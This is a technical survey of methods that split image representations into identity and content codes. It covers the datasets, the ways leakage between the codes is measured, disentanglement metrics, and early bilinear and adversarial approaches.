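# Separating identity from content in image representations, and whether the separated parts are interpretable

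## Identity, content and the codes that hold them

Some neural networks describe an image with two lists of numbers. They are meant to separate identity, which stays the same across all pictures of a person or object, from what changes between pictures, such as pose, facial expression or lighting. Much of the literature calls the part that changes content. Researchers call a description disentangled when each list responds only to the changes it is meant to capture. They want such descriptions for editing images, for example to give a face a different expression, and because they hope people could interpret the separated parts.

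The Cars3D test images are about the simplest case. *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement* (Gabbay and Hoshen, 2019) describes them as renderings of 183 computer models of cars, each from 24 directions and 4 heights, which makes 17,568 pictures. A person could describe any of them as "this car, seen from there", so there are only 279 things to describe (183 cars and 96 viewpoints) instead of 17,568. Because the two parts of the description can be recombined, someone who knows the 96 viewpoints and has one picture of a new car can roughly imagine the other 95. The car model and the camera angle are both factors of variation, meaning properties of the scene that can change, and the networks have to find them from the pixels.

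### Codes and the networks that make them

A code, or latent code, is a short list of numbers that represents an image. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, while Gabbay and Hoshen used codes with 256 numbers for identity and 128 for content. "Latent" means that these numbers are not observed in the data. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a code, and a generator (or decoder) turns a code into an image. An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a generator trained together. Training passes an image through the encoder and the resulting code through the generator, then measures how far the output is from the original. This distance is the reconstruction loss, and training adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce it. The loss can be a plain difference between pixels, but Gabbay and Hoshen used a perceptual loss, which compares the responses of another network,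 already trained to classify photographs, to the two images.

A reconstruction loss does not favour separating identity from content. An autoencoder could spread information about the car and the viewpoint over its whole code and still redraw every picture. Using two codes is not enough by itself, and the method also has to limit what each code carries. Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016) point out in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training* that all the information about an image may otherwise flow through the code for the changing factors, so that the generator's output no longer depends on the other code.

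The variational autoencoder, or VAE, limits it with noise. For each image its encoder puts out the mean and the spread of a bell-shaped distribution, and the generator receives a random draw from that distribution. Training minimises

E[−log p(x | z)] + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ),

where x is the image, z the code, q(z | x) the encoder's distribution for that image, and p(z) a fixed reference distribution, usually the standard normal. The average E runs over draws of z from q(z | x). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the reference. It falls to zero when every image gets the reference distribution itself, and then the code carries no information about the image at all. So the KL term works like a price on information. Uddin and Xu (2024), in *DualContrast*, a method for separating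 an object's form from its changing state, put a separate price on each of two codes. When they dropped the price on one code and kept a high one on the other, the reconstruction ran entirely through the free code and the other turned into random numbers with no relation to the image.

Contrastive learning can do without a generator. In the usual recipe, as von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, lay it out, one takes an image, makes two altered copies by cropping, flipping or distorting the colours, and trains the encoder to give both copies similar codes. On its own this has a useless solution, the same code for every image. The training therefore also pushes apart the codes of different images. The common loss, InfoNCE, adds up over the K images of a batch the quantity

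−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ) ],

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the codes of the two copies of image i, sim is a similarity score such as the cosine of the angle between them, and τ is a constant called the temperature. It amounts to a multiple-choice question with K answers: which of these codes comes from the same original? The choice of pairs decides what survives in the code. If the copies differ in colour, colour is no help in matching them, and the encoder has a reason to drop it.

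Mutual information is the quantity behind much of this. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(a; b) = H(a) − H(a | b),

where H(a) is the uncertainty about a, in bits, and H(a | b) is what remains of it once b is known. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Pick a Cars3D picture at random, and the uncertainty about its viewpoint is log₂ 96, about 6.6 bits. Learning which car it shows leaves all 6.6 bits in place, because every car appears once in every viewpoint. Had some cars appeared only from the front, the car would give away something about the viewpoint and the mutual information would be positive. InfoNCE connects to this as well: minimising it pushes up a lower bound on the mutual information between the codes of the two copies.

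### An image in three parts

Gabbay and Hoshen write an image as

x = G(e, s, c),

where G is the generator, e the identity, s the style and c the content. The identity code has to include everything that all images of one identity share. Content is the information that stays unchanged if one transfers the image to another identity. A head turned to the left is turned to the left on anybody. Style is what remains: it belongs to the single image, the identity label does not cover it, and nobody expects it to carry over. For faces they give noise, lighting and background as examples. They then require

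I(c; e) = 0 and I(c; s) = 0.

Style and identity may depend on each other. For example, if one class is photographs of shoes and another is line drawings of shoes, colours and textures vary within the first class but have no counterpart in the second.

Gabbay and Hoshen call the difference between content and style semantic and leave it to careful design; the equations do not determine it. Lighting, for example, is hard to place, since a shadow falling from the left could be transferred from one face to another about as well as a smile could.

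This is one reason most methods have only two codes. Identity labels show which pictures are of the same person, but not which differences among those pictures should carry over to someone else. Researchers avoid the problem by assuming that pictures of different identities differ much more than pictures of the same one. Style then accounts for little of the variation, and several earlier methods let a single code hold both identity and style. Gabbay and Hoshen's method, LORD, sets the style input to zero, which leaves no code for any remaining variation.

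Cars3D has no leftover variation, because the car model and the direction and height of the view completely determine the image. To test what happens when there is some, Gabbay and Hoshen merged the 163 cars in their training set into 50 groups of similar models and gave each group one label, so that the exact car could vary within an identity. The reconstructions got worse, and the car no longer stayed the same when the viewpoint changed. For shoes, they instead sorted the images of each class by appearance into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a separate identity. This makes style part of identity, and it works if it is acceptable to have a hundred identities per class instead of one.

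### The same words with other meanings

Some papers in this field use "content" with the opposite meaning. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the part that two views share the content, and the part that may change the style. Uddin and Xu separate content from transformation. In their protein images, content is which protein it is, and transformation is its current folded shape. Mathieu and colleagues call the factors that the label covers "specified" and the rest "unspecified". *Deep Visual Analogy-Making* (Reed, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) uses identity units and pose units.

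In *Rethinking Content and Style*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021) reach the same usage as Gabbay and Hoshen in a different way. They define content as whatever matters most for reconstructing images across the whole dataset. For faces, that turns out to be pose, and identity becomes part of what they call style.

Confusion over which factor to call style and which to call content is old. Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, proposed an early mathematical model for two-factor problems, in which one factor supplies a set of basis images and the other the weights for mixing them. They fitted it to the same photographs twice, once with head pose as the style and once with the person as the style, and both versions rebuilt the faces. They call the two labels arbitrary for tasks that require generalising over both factors.

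Work on paintings uses "content" in another sense. In *SCFlow* (2025), content is the subject of a picture and style is the artistic manner, so pictures of a cat in different styles share the same content. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) follows this usage and includes Japanese ink painting among its styles. Neither part is inherently constant, since one can keep the cat and vary the brushwork, or keep the brushwork and vary the subject.

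| Work | Identity (what stays the same) | Content (what changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Gabbay and Hoshen | class | content, with style for leftovers |
| Mathieu and colleagues | specified factors | unspecified factors |
| Reed and colleagues | identity | pose |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | content | style |
| Uddin and Xu | content | transformation |
| Ren and colleagues, on faces | style | content |
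| Tenenbaum and Freeman | either word, depending on the task | the other word |
| *SCFlow* | content, if the subject stays fixed | style, if the manner varies |

### The datasets

The experiments repeatedly use six image collections. One of them, Cars3D, comes from renderings by Reed and colleagues, who reported 199 car models at 24 angles. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) also gives 199 models but lists 17,568 images, a total that fits only 183 models, each shown from 24 directions and 4 heights. Gabbay and Hoshen train on 163 of the cars and keep 20 for testing, so the test images show cars that were not in the training set.

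SmallNORB (Huang and LeCun, 2005, *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*) consists of photographs of 50 toys in five categories: animals, human figures, planes, trucks and cars. Two cameras photographed each toy under 6 lighting conditions, from 9 elevations and 18 directions, which makes 48,600 pairs of greyscale images. 25 of the toys are for training and the other 25 for testing. Generalising to a new toy from so few is hard, and Mathieu and colleagues found planes especially difficult to reconstruct.

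Shapes3D and dSprites consist entirely of artificial images. Shapes3D (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*) shows an object in a simple room. Floor, wall and object each take 10 hues, and the object has 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 orientations. Every combination occurs exactly once, for a total of 480,000 images. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) shows a flat white shape on a plain background. The shape is a square, ellipse or heart, and it has 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis, which gives 737,280 images. Colour is listed as a sixth factor but has only one value, so five factors vary. Neither dataset has a natural identity factor, so an experimenter who needs one has to choose it, and shape is the obvious choice.

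The *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, from MMLAB at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, about twenty per person. Each photograph comes with 40 yes-or-no attributes and the positions of five points on the face. Poses and backgrounds vary widely, and nobody controlled which combinations occur. Gabbay and Hoshen keep 1,000 of the celebrities for testing.

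*Recognition of human actions* describes KTH, a dataset of 2,391 video sequences, each about four seconds long, of 25 people walking, jogging, running, boxing, waving and clapping in front of plain backgrounds. The people were filmed in three outdoor scenarios, one of them with different clothes, and one indoor scenario. In experiments that separate identity from content, the identity is usually the person and the content is mostly the position of their limbs.

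### Permanent in the person, constant in the data

The definitions are easy to apply to Cars3D but hard to apply to faces. New's *Teaching Computers to Recognize Faces* mentions "wearing hat", "oval face" and "mustache" among the attributes in CelebA. A hat can be taken off and an oval face is permanent, but a moustache is somewhere in between, as are most of the features by which people recognise one another.

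Gabbay and Hoshen define identity as what all images of a person share, so the same object can end up in different codes for different people. Glasses belong to identity for a celebrity who wears them in all twenty photographs, but not for one who wears them in only seven of twenty.

Hairstyle has already caused a quiet disagreement about what belongs to identity. Gabbay and Hoshen compared LORD with a variant that computes the content code with an encoder, and the variant transferred hairstyle along with pose from one celebrity to another. They counted this as a fault, so they treat hair as part of a person's identity, although actors change their hair between roles. Mathieu and colleagues list age among a speaker's attributes, along with gender and accent. This is reasonable for recordings made in one afternoon, but much less so for photographs taken over a thirty-year career.

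These cases involve two notions of identity. One is what is permanent in a person, such as the shape of the skull, and the other is what happens to be constant across the pictures labeled as that person. Only the second can be learned from an identity label. The change of clothes in KTH matters because without it a network would have little basis for separating a man from his coat, and could put the coat in the identity code without violating the definition.

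Researchers also deliberately change what counts as identity and what counts as content. In one of their set-ups for SmallNORB, Gabbay and Hoshen treat lighting and elevation as part of the identity and leave only the direction as content, so each toy becomes 54 identities. With the Radboud Faces Database, which contains photographs of 67 people making eight expressions, they use the expression as the identity label, and who the person is becomes part of the content. The method itself doesn't change, which shows that "identity" here means little more than whatever the label marks.

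The hardest case is a celebrity who smiles in every photograph. Her smile counts as identity because all her images share it, but also as content because it can be transferred to anyone else's face. The independence condition cannot fully hold here, because a content code that records expressions faithfully reveals a little about who is in the picture. A frown, for example, rules her out. A network can avoid this by putting her smile into the identity code, but then she may well keep smiling when someone requests an image of her frowning. That is an error only if the smile was meant to count as content.

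Some authors relax the independence condition. Von Kügelgen and colleagues let the changing part depend on the constant part, so that who a person is may influence how often she smiles. They still count anything that never changes between paired images as constant. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) replaces independence with the geometric condition that small changes in the two parts must move the image in perpendicular directions. Because this condition restricts only how the image changes, the parts can occur together in any proportions. This looks like an advantage for data such as celebrity photographs, where some combinations are much more common than others.

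### How much the training data reveal

Methods also differ in the information they use besides the pixels. If every training image is labelled with its identity and content, an encoder can learn to predict both, and a generator can learn to produce images from them. Cars3D and SmallNORB allow this because their makers recorded every camera position, but few photograph collections include such records. Other methods need labels for only a few images. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (2021) uses 100 or 1,000 labelled examples for each attribute of interest and none for the remaining attributes. For Shapes3D, 100 examples are 0.02% of the dataset.

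Class-supervised methods train with identity labels but no labels for pose, expression or other attributes. Content is then everything the identity label does not cover. Identity labels are often easy to obtain. For example, tracking one face through a video yields many images of the same person in different poses. LORD uses this kind of supervision, as does the method of Mathieu and colleagues, which only requires information about which images share a label.

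Related images can also help a network separate factors. Reed and colleagues trained on triples in which the third picture shows, say, the car from the first at the angle of the second. A row of switches indicates which numbers to take from which picture. Since the target differs from both inputs, the network cannot succeed by copying. Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, use weak labels that identify the single factor that changed between two images. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) relies on "match pairing", in which the paired images differ in a known subset of the factors. Contrastive learning uses altered copies of the same image. These copies are unlabelled, but people chose alterations such as crops and colour shifts because they preserve the picture's meaning,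 and von Kügelgen and colleagues grant that this is arguably weak supervision.

The last group of methods uses only images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that disentanglement from images alone is impossible without inductive biases (built-in assumptions) about both the model and the data. Ren and colleagues accept this result and assume that the factors that matter most for reconstruction belong together in one code. For the faces in CelebA, those factors amount to pose. On a dataset where identity affected the pixels more than pose did, the same assumption would put identity in that code and pose in the other.

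## How leakage between the codes is defined and measured

Whatever information a method trains on, someone has to check afterwards that its two codes are really separate. Kahana and Hoshen, in *A Contrastive Objective for Learning Disentangled Representations*, set two requirements for the content code c. The first is invariance:

P(identity | c) = P(identity).

Seeing the code must not change the odds on who or what is in the picture. This is the same condition as the zero mutual information between content and identity in Gabbay and Hoshen's definition. The second requirement is informativeness:

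I(attributes; c) = I(attributes; image),

where the attributes are pose, lighting and anything else that varies independently of identity. The encoder computes the code from the image, so the code cannot hold more about the attributes than the image does, and the right-hand side is a ceiling. Identity leaking into the content code is a failure of invariance. The identity code has a matching pair of requirements, with identity and attributes exchanged.

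Two useless codes for Cars3D show why both requirements are necessary. A code that is always the number 7 is perfectly invariant to the car's identity, but it holds none of the 6.6 bits needed to pick out one of 96 viewpoints. A copy of the image holds all 6.6 bits, but it is not invariant, because it also holds all 7.5 bits (log₂ 183) needed to pick out the car.

Class-supervised methods can train for invariance directly, but most aim at informativeness only indirectly, by requiring the generator to rebuild the image. Kahana and Hoshen point out that rebuilding only requires the content code and the correct identity together to determine the picture. Suppose each car had its own random numbering of the 96 viewpoints, so that 17 meant a front view of one car and a rear view of another. The generator could still redraw every picture, but from the number alone you could tell nothing about the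 car and almost nothing about the viewpoint. This numbering lacks alignment, meaning that a content code stands for the same thing whatever the identity. Alignment isn't guaranteed without further assumptions, although Kahana and Hoshen find that learned codes often have it.

### Probes and their chance levels

The most common test is a probe in each direction. Gabbay and Hoshen train one classifier to name the identity from the content code and another to name the content from the identity code. Accuracy means little until one compares it with guessing. A guess among 183 equally common cars is right 0.55% of the time, and a guess among 96 viewpoints 1.04%. For one variant of LORD, in which encoders compute both codes, the first classifier was right 92% of the time and the second 97%. Fano's inequality, a standard result, turns an error rate ε into a lower bound on mutual information:

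I(identity; c) ≥ log₂ K − h(ε) − ε log₂(K − 1),

where K is the number of identities and h(ε) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. With K = 183 and ε = 0.08 this comes to 7.5 − 0.4 − 0.6, or about 6.5 bits. The content code of that variant therefore holds most of what there is to know about which car it is.

High probe accuracy proves leakage, but low accuracy may just mean that the probe was too weak. For example, content codes might be pairs of numbers, with one person's codes on a small circle and another's on a larger circle around it. No straight line separates the two people, but the distance from the centre always identifies them. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* checks its leftover code with linear classifiers only, so it would not reliably detect this kind of leakage. Kahana and Hoshen train deep classifiers at several regularisation strengths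 and keep the one that generalises best. Some of their results are still just below chance (0.245 against 0.251 on Shapes3D), which they attribute to slight overfitting by the probe.

How strong a probe should be depends on what the code is for. Someone who wants to make face data anonymous should use the strongest probe available. For other purposes, it matters more how easily the information can be extracted. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) treats the capacity a predictor needs to use a code as part of the code's quality, and measures it separately.

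Chance levels also depend on what counts as an identity. Gabbay and Hoshen's main SmallNORB set-up divides each toy into 54 identities, which puts chance below 0.1%, while Kahana and Hoshen report a chance level of 2.1% on the same photographs. Raw accuracies from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

Leakage tests also differ in whether the encoder was trained on the test identities. A probe can only predict identities it was trained on, so its training and test images must show the same cars, but the encoder need not have seen those cars. Gabbay and Hoshen keep 20 cars out of training for Cars3D, but for KTH and the Radboud faces they hold out a tenth of the images, and the same people appear in the training and test sets. Even for Cars3D, they give a chance level below 1%, whereas chance among 20 cars would be 5%, so the probe must have covered many cars from the training set.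 A stricter test would use only new cars, training the probe on some images of each and testing it on the rest.

### Landmarks instead of labels

CelebA has no labels for head pose, so Gabbay and Hoshen instead use the positions of 68 facial landmarks, points along features such as the eyes, mouth and jaw. They fit a linear regression that predicts these positions from the identity code. A larger error is better, because it means the identity code contains less information about pose. The methods they compare have errors from 3.14 to 4.75, but there is no chance level for comparison, such as the error from predicting the average landmark positions for every photograph. The method with the best result, 4.75, could therefore still leak some pose information into the identity code.

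Even that baseline would not be quite right, because landmarks depend on the shape of the face as well as its pose. A perfect identity code would encode that shape, so it should predict the landmarks somewhat better than the average face does.

Kahana and Hoshen instead predict the landmarks from the content code, using a small neural network, and list zero as the optimal error. But an error of zero would require the content code to contain the shape of the face, which is leakage. In their comparison, the code that leaked the most identity also had the lowest landmark error.

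### Swaps

Probes test the codes but not the generator. The swap test also covers the generator, by having it produce an image from one picture's identity code and another's content code. Researchers often arrange the resulting images in a grid, with one code fixed along each row and the other down each column, and judge them by eye. *CLEAR* (2025) still follows this protocol. It also holds one code fixed and moves the other in a straight line between its values for two pictures, to check whether only the intended property changes.

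Gabbay and Hoshen measure the quality of the swap with LPIPS, a distance similar to the perceptual loss they use in training. For Cars3D, they can compare the output with a real image, because the dataset contains the first car from the second car's viewpoint. CelebA has no such image, so they take two photographs of one celebrity and try to reconstruct the second. They use the identity code from the first photograph and a content code from a photograph of someone else whose facial landmarks most closely match those in the second. Some of the resulting error comes from the imperfect landmark match rather than the codes.

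Swap error can be low even when the codes leak badly. In the LORD variant where a probe identified the car from the content code 92% of the time, the swap error was 0.082, compared with 0.078 for the full method, whose probes performed at chance. The generator probably took the car's identity from the identity code and ignored the same information in the content code.

In another model, the generator did use the leaked information. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, studied a network trained on handwritten digits, with the digit as the identity and the content code called "style". A linear probe read the digit from the content code 100% of the time, where chance is 10%. They then swapped codes between images and had a separate classifier, trained only on real digits, judge the output. In 96.5% of cases, the output showed the digit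 from the image that supplied the content code. When they drew content codes at random and asked for a particular digit, the output showed that digit 16% of the time. This model and the previous one had almost equally bad probe results but behaved in opposite ways, so both tests are needed to distinguish them.

This failure is easy to overlook because many models come with a different check, that the content codes taken together follow a standard normal distribution. Bach and colleagues prove that this rules out nothing. Draw codes from a normal distribution, cut the space into ten equally likely regions, and let the region decide the digit. The overall distribution is still exactly normal, and the code determines the digit completely. They also split the total mismatch that arises when one draws the two codes separately into four terms:

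KL( q(c) ‖ p(c) ) + I(c; y) + E[ KL( q(e | y) ‖ p(e | y) ) ] + I(e; c | y).

Here y is the identity label, e the identity code, q the distribution of codes from the encoder, and p the distribution used for sampling. The usual check covers the first term, but leakage is the second. The third is large if the sampled identity codes do not resemble real ones, and the fourth is large if the two codes remain linked among images of the same identity. Bach and colleagues found the same failure to detect leakage in four other models, where probes correctly predicted the digit 74% to 93% of the time. But those models have no separate identity code, so there was no reason to expect their codes to exclude the digit.

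Generated images are harder to score when there is no correct answer, as in artistic style transfer, where the output should match the reference's style but not its subject. *RB-Modulation* (2024) found that two common similarity scores, DINO and CLIP-I, rose when objects from the reference leaked into the output. *Only-Style* (2025) instead uses a vision-language model to check whether the reference's subject appears in the output.

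### Retrieval across identities

Kahana and Hoshen also test content codes by search. They take the code of one test image, find the nearest code among the images of each other identity, and count how often the two images' attributes match, allowing small differences in some numeric attributes. The test doesn't use a generator, and a code that represented the same attributes differently for each car would fail it.

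The test is less good at detecting leakage. On Shapes3D, identity could be predicted from one method's content code 89% of the time, against a chance level of 25%, yet searches using that code found correct matches 86% of the time. A second method leaked less (70%) but found fewer correct matches (76%). Kahana and Hoshen call the first result surprising. One explanation is that every candidate in a given search has the same identity. If identity and pose occupy separate dimensions, the squared distance is the sum of an identity part and a pose part, and the identity part is about equal for all candidates, so it does not affect which one is nearest. It can affect the result when the search covers all identities at once. Kahana and Hoshen also run this kind of search, but only to produce example pictures that the reader judges by eye.

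### Scores for single dimensions

A separate family of measures comes from research that tries to give every factor its own dimension of the code. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a predictor for each factor and records R_ij, how important dimension j was for predicting factor i. Dividing by the column total gives P_ij, the share of dimension j's importance that goes to factor i. With K factors, the disentanglement of the dimension is

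D_j = 1 + Σᵢ P_ij log_K P_ij,

which is 1 if the dimension serves a single factor and 0 if it serves all of them equally. The overall score is an average weighted by importance. Completeness applies the same formula along the other direction of the table and asks whether each factor sits in one dimension. Informativeness, in this framework, is how accurately the predictors recover the factors.

The mutual information gap, or MIG, takes the two dimensions that say the most about each factor v and averages

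[ I(z₍₁₎; v) − I(z₍₂₎; v) ] / H(v)

over the factors, where z₍₁₎ is the best dimension and z₍₂₎ the runner-up.

The two measures can give opposite results. If two dimensions of a code each store the viewpoint and nothing else, the gap for viewpoint is zero, while DCI disentanglement is perfect. If instead a single dimension holds a catalogue number that identifies both the car and the viewpoint, and the other dimensions hold noise, then in principle the gap is perfect for both factors and DCI disentanglement is zero.

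Trained models show milder versions of this. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, show two models of Shapes3D that look about equally well separated. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the other has 0.33 and 0.94. They conclude that MIG really measures completeness. Across many models, most of the scores are correlated, strongly on dSprites and mildly on other datasets, but the ranking also changes with the method used to compute the importance table.

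Other papers find fault with individual measures. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) constructs a code that meets the paper's definition of disentanglement but gets a DCI score of only 0.6. Every architecture tested on Shapes3D in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) had a BetaVAE score, another common measure, between 0.225 and 0.238, so the score hardly distinguished them.

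Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested three measures on artificial codes whose quality they knew in advance. The measures were DCI, R² (a regression score) and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with the dimension that correlates with it best. MCC was the most popular of the three in the 62 papers they reviewed. Random numbers unrelated to the factors scored 0.83 on MCC when the code had half as many dimensions as there were samples, because the largest of many chance correlations can be high. The fault in DCI was that its score for a thoroughly mixed code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of dimensions grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. R² was the most reliable of the three, but it cannot distinguish a mixed code from a separated one.

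Joshi and colleagues advise reporting every score next to that of a random code, which gives the chance level. They consider MCC unreliable with fewer than ten samples per dimension, so a content code of 128 numbers requires at least 1,280 labelled images.

All these measures need labels for the true factors, which few photograph collections record, and Locatello and colleagues use 10,000 examples to get stable scores. Do and Tran (2019) note in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* that even a perfect DCI result covers only the labelled factors, so a dimension may also hold unlabelled information about the image.

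### From dimensions to blocks

Measures for single dimensions do not carry over directly to an identity code and a content code. Each code is a block of numbers, and nobody claims that the individual numbers mean anything. A content code may spread the viewpoint over all 128 of its numbers and contain no information about which car is shown. Its MIG would be close to zero even though the separation is perfect. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) rejects the popular scores because its codes spread each factor over many coordinates.

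One fix is to add up the importances within each block before computing the disentanglement score. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) developed this method for codes with several levels of grouping, and *Neural Systematic Binder* (2022) does the same for its blocks. A small amount of mixing lowers the score considerably. If 90% of the content block's importance goes to viewpoint and 10% to the car, the block's score is 0.53.

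Summing importances does not help when both blocks contain the same information. If both encode the car, the predictor can use only the identity code to predict it, and the content block gets no importance for the car despite the leak. A probe given only the content code avoids this problem.

In *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement*, Liu, Thermos and colleagues (2020) measure leakage without labelled factors. Their codes hold layout and appearance, but the method works for any two codes. They compute the distance between every pair of images in each code, then measure whether pairs that are far apart in one code are also far apart in the other. This distance correlation ranges from 0 to 1. A value near 0 can mean good separation, but it can also mean that one code holds everything and the other is noise. Do and Tran raise the same objection to using only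 the mutual information between codes.

Liu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, Information Over Bias. They train one network to rebuild the images from the code and another to rebuild them from a constant, and divide the second network's error by the first's. A ratio of 1 means the code contains no information about the image.

They tried both measures on computer-generated pictures of teapots, with the true outline as one code and the true colours as the other. The distance correlation was 0.17. It fell to 0.05 when they replaced the colours with random numbers, so the useless code looked better separated than the correct one. Information Over Bias reflected the replacement, dropping from 2.47 to 0.76. It worked less well when they replaced the outline, because the random version still scored 1.41, well above 1 and not far below the true outline's 1.73.

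## Separating the codes by constraining the encoders

A sure way to keep identity out of the content code is to give everyone in the same pose exactly the same code. The bilinear model of Tenenbaum and Freeman does this. It stores one vector for each pose and one for each person, and computes every picture from a pair of them:

y_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ w_ijk cᵢ eⱼ,

where y_k is the brightness of pixel k, c is the pose vector, e is the person vector, and the weights w are the same for all pictures. "Bilinear" means that if one vector stays fixed, every pixel is a linear function of the other.

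Suppose a picture has only two pixels, each vector has two numbers, and the weights give

pixel 1 = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂,
pixel 2 = c₁e₂ + c₂e₁.

A person with e = (3, 1) in pose c = (1, 2) then has pixel values 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 6 = 7. In pose (2, 0) the same person has 6 and 2. Someone else, with e = (1, 1), has 3 and 3 in the first pose. Doubling the first pose vector to (2, 4) and halving the first person's vector to (1.5, 0.5) gives the same pixel values as before, 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 6 = 7.

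The pictures therefore don't determine the vectors' lengths. Doubling all the pose vectors and halving all the person vectors produces the same pictures. One can also mix the numbers within the pose vectors, by applying any invertible matrix to all of them, and undo the mixing in the weights. A single number in a pose vector therefore has no fixed meaning, but the whole vector stands for the same pose whoever is in the picture, because the training data include every person in every pose, with labels for both.

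Tenenbaum and Freeman fitted these models with the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. In one test, they used pictures of 11 people in 15 poses and represented each person with a matrix instead of a vector to make the model more flexible. They fitted the model to ten people, then used it to classify the poses of the eleventh by alternately estimating the poses and refitting the new person's matrix. It classified 73.9% of the poses correctly, compared with 53.9% for picking the most similar training picture and 6.7% for random guessing.

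The model has two practical weaknesses. First, it requires a new optimisation for every new picture. To find the vectors for one new face under a new light, the program went back and forth between the two vectors 14 times. Second, it can only add pictures together. The pixel-by-pixel average of two shapes looks like a double exposure, so Tenenbaum and Freeman had to line up the noses by hand and blur the photographs.

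A neural generator can move and bend shapes, and an amortised encoder computes a picture's code in one pass instead of running a separate optimisation for each picture. But the encoder computes the content code from the whole picture, including the face, so the design no longer keeps identity out of that code. The methods from 2016 to 2018 each add a constraint to compensate.

### Swapped codes and a discriminator

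Mathieu and colleagues use a single encoder that outputs an identity code e, which is an ordinary vector, and the mean and spread of a distribution for the content code c, as in a variational autoencoder. Each training step takes two pictures of one person, x₁ and x₁′, and a picture x₂ of someone else.

The generator first rebuilds x₁ from its own content code and the identity code of x₁′. The pose of x₁ has to come from the content code, because x₁′ may show a different pose. This does not yet give the generator any reason to use the identity code. So it also combines the content code of x₁ with the identity code of x₂, which should give the second person in the first person's pose. The dataset may contain no such photograph to compare the result with. Mathieu and colleagues use a discriminator instead, a network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones while the generator learns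 to produce pictures that it misclassifies. This arrangement is called adversarial training. The discriminator D receives the label of the second person along with the picture. The full loss is

E[−log p(x₁ | c₁, e₁′)] + KL( q(c₁ | x₁) ‖ p(c) ) + λ L_adv,

L_adv = log D(x₂, id₂) + log(1 − D(G(c₁, e₂), id₂)),

where λ is a weight. Training adjusts D to raise L_adv, and the encoder and generator to lower it.

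This stops the generator from ignoring the identity code. If it took everything from the content code, it would draw the first person, and the discriminator would easily reject that as a picture of the second. But the discriminator receives only pictures, so the content code can still contain identity information as long as the generator doesn't use it. The discriminator also accepts any realistic picture of the second person, in any pose. And it needs a label for every identity, so it grows with the number of identities, a drawback that Szabó and colleagues point out.

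Mathieu and colleagues found very little leakage of identity into the content code. They used a two-layer probe to identify people in Extended Yale B, which contains photographs of 28 people under varying position and lighting. The probe was wrong 96.4% of the time from the content code, which is the error rate of guessing among 28 people, and 0.08% of the time from the identity code. But all 28 people were in the training set. On NORB photographs of toys that the encoder had never seen, errors in predicting the toy's category from the content code were again at chance (79.9%, against 80.0% for guessing), but errors from the identity code rose to 13.5%, from 2.6% on the training toys.

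### A discriminator for the codes themselves

If the problem is that the discriminator only receives pictures, one can give it the codes. Denton and Birodkar (2017) do this with DrNet, in *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations from Video*. They call the model unsupervised because nobody labels the frames, but it relies on knowing which frames come from the same clip, which is a kind of identity label that treats each clip as one identity.

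DrNet has a separate encoder for each code. From a frame x_t it takes the identity code, and from a frame k steps later the content code, and the generator has to produce the later frame. The loss for the encoders and generator is

‖G(e(x_t), c(x_{t+k})) − x_{t+k}‖² + α ‖e(x_t) − e(x_{t+k})‖² + β L_adv,

where e(x) and c(x) are the codes of frame x, and α and β are weights. The second term keeps the identity code steady through the clip. For the third, a discriminator receives two content codes and puts out the probability D that they come from the same clip. It trains on pairs from the same clip and from different clips. The content encoder trains on pairs from the same clip to minimise

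L_adv = −½ log D − ½ log(1 − D).

This is smallest, about 0.69, when D is one half and the discriminator is merely guessing. At D = 0.9 it is 1.20.

The constraint acts directly on the content encoder, so training pushes it to remove identity from the code rather than leave it in a form the generator can't use. Denton and Birodkar tested this on NORB, which they turned into videos of rotating toys. Without the discriminator, a classifier recognised the object from the content code 80.8% of the time and from the identity code 72.6% of the time. Adding the discriminator changed these figures to 60.9% and 93.3%.

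But 60.9% is a lot of leakage. Denton and Birodkar compare their results with those of Mathieu and colleagues, whose identity code gave 86.5% accuracy on the five toy categories. If the task is the same, guessing would give 20%, and Mathieu and colleagues' content code scored very close to that. The content encoder only has to fool the discriminator it is trained against, here a small network with two layers of 100 units. A classifier trained afterwards on the finished codes can detect what that network missed.

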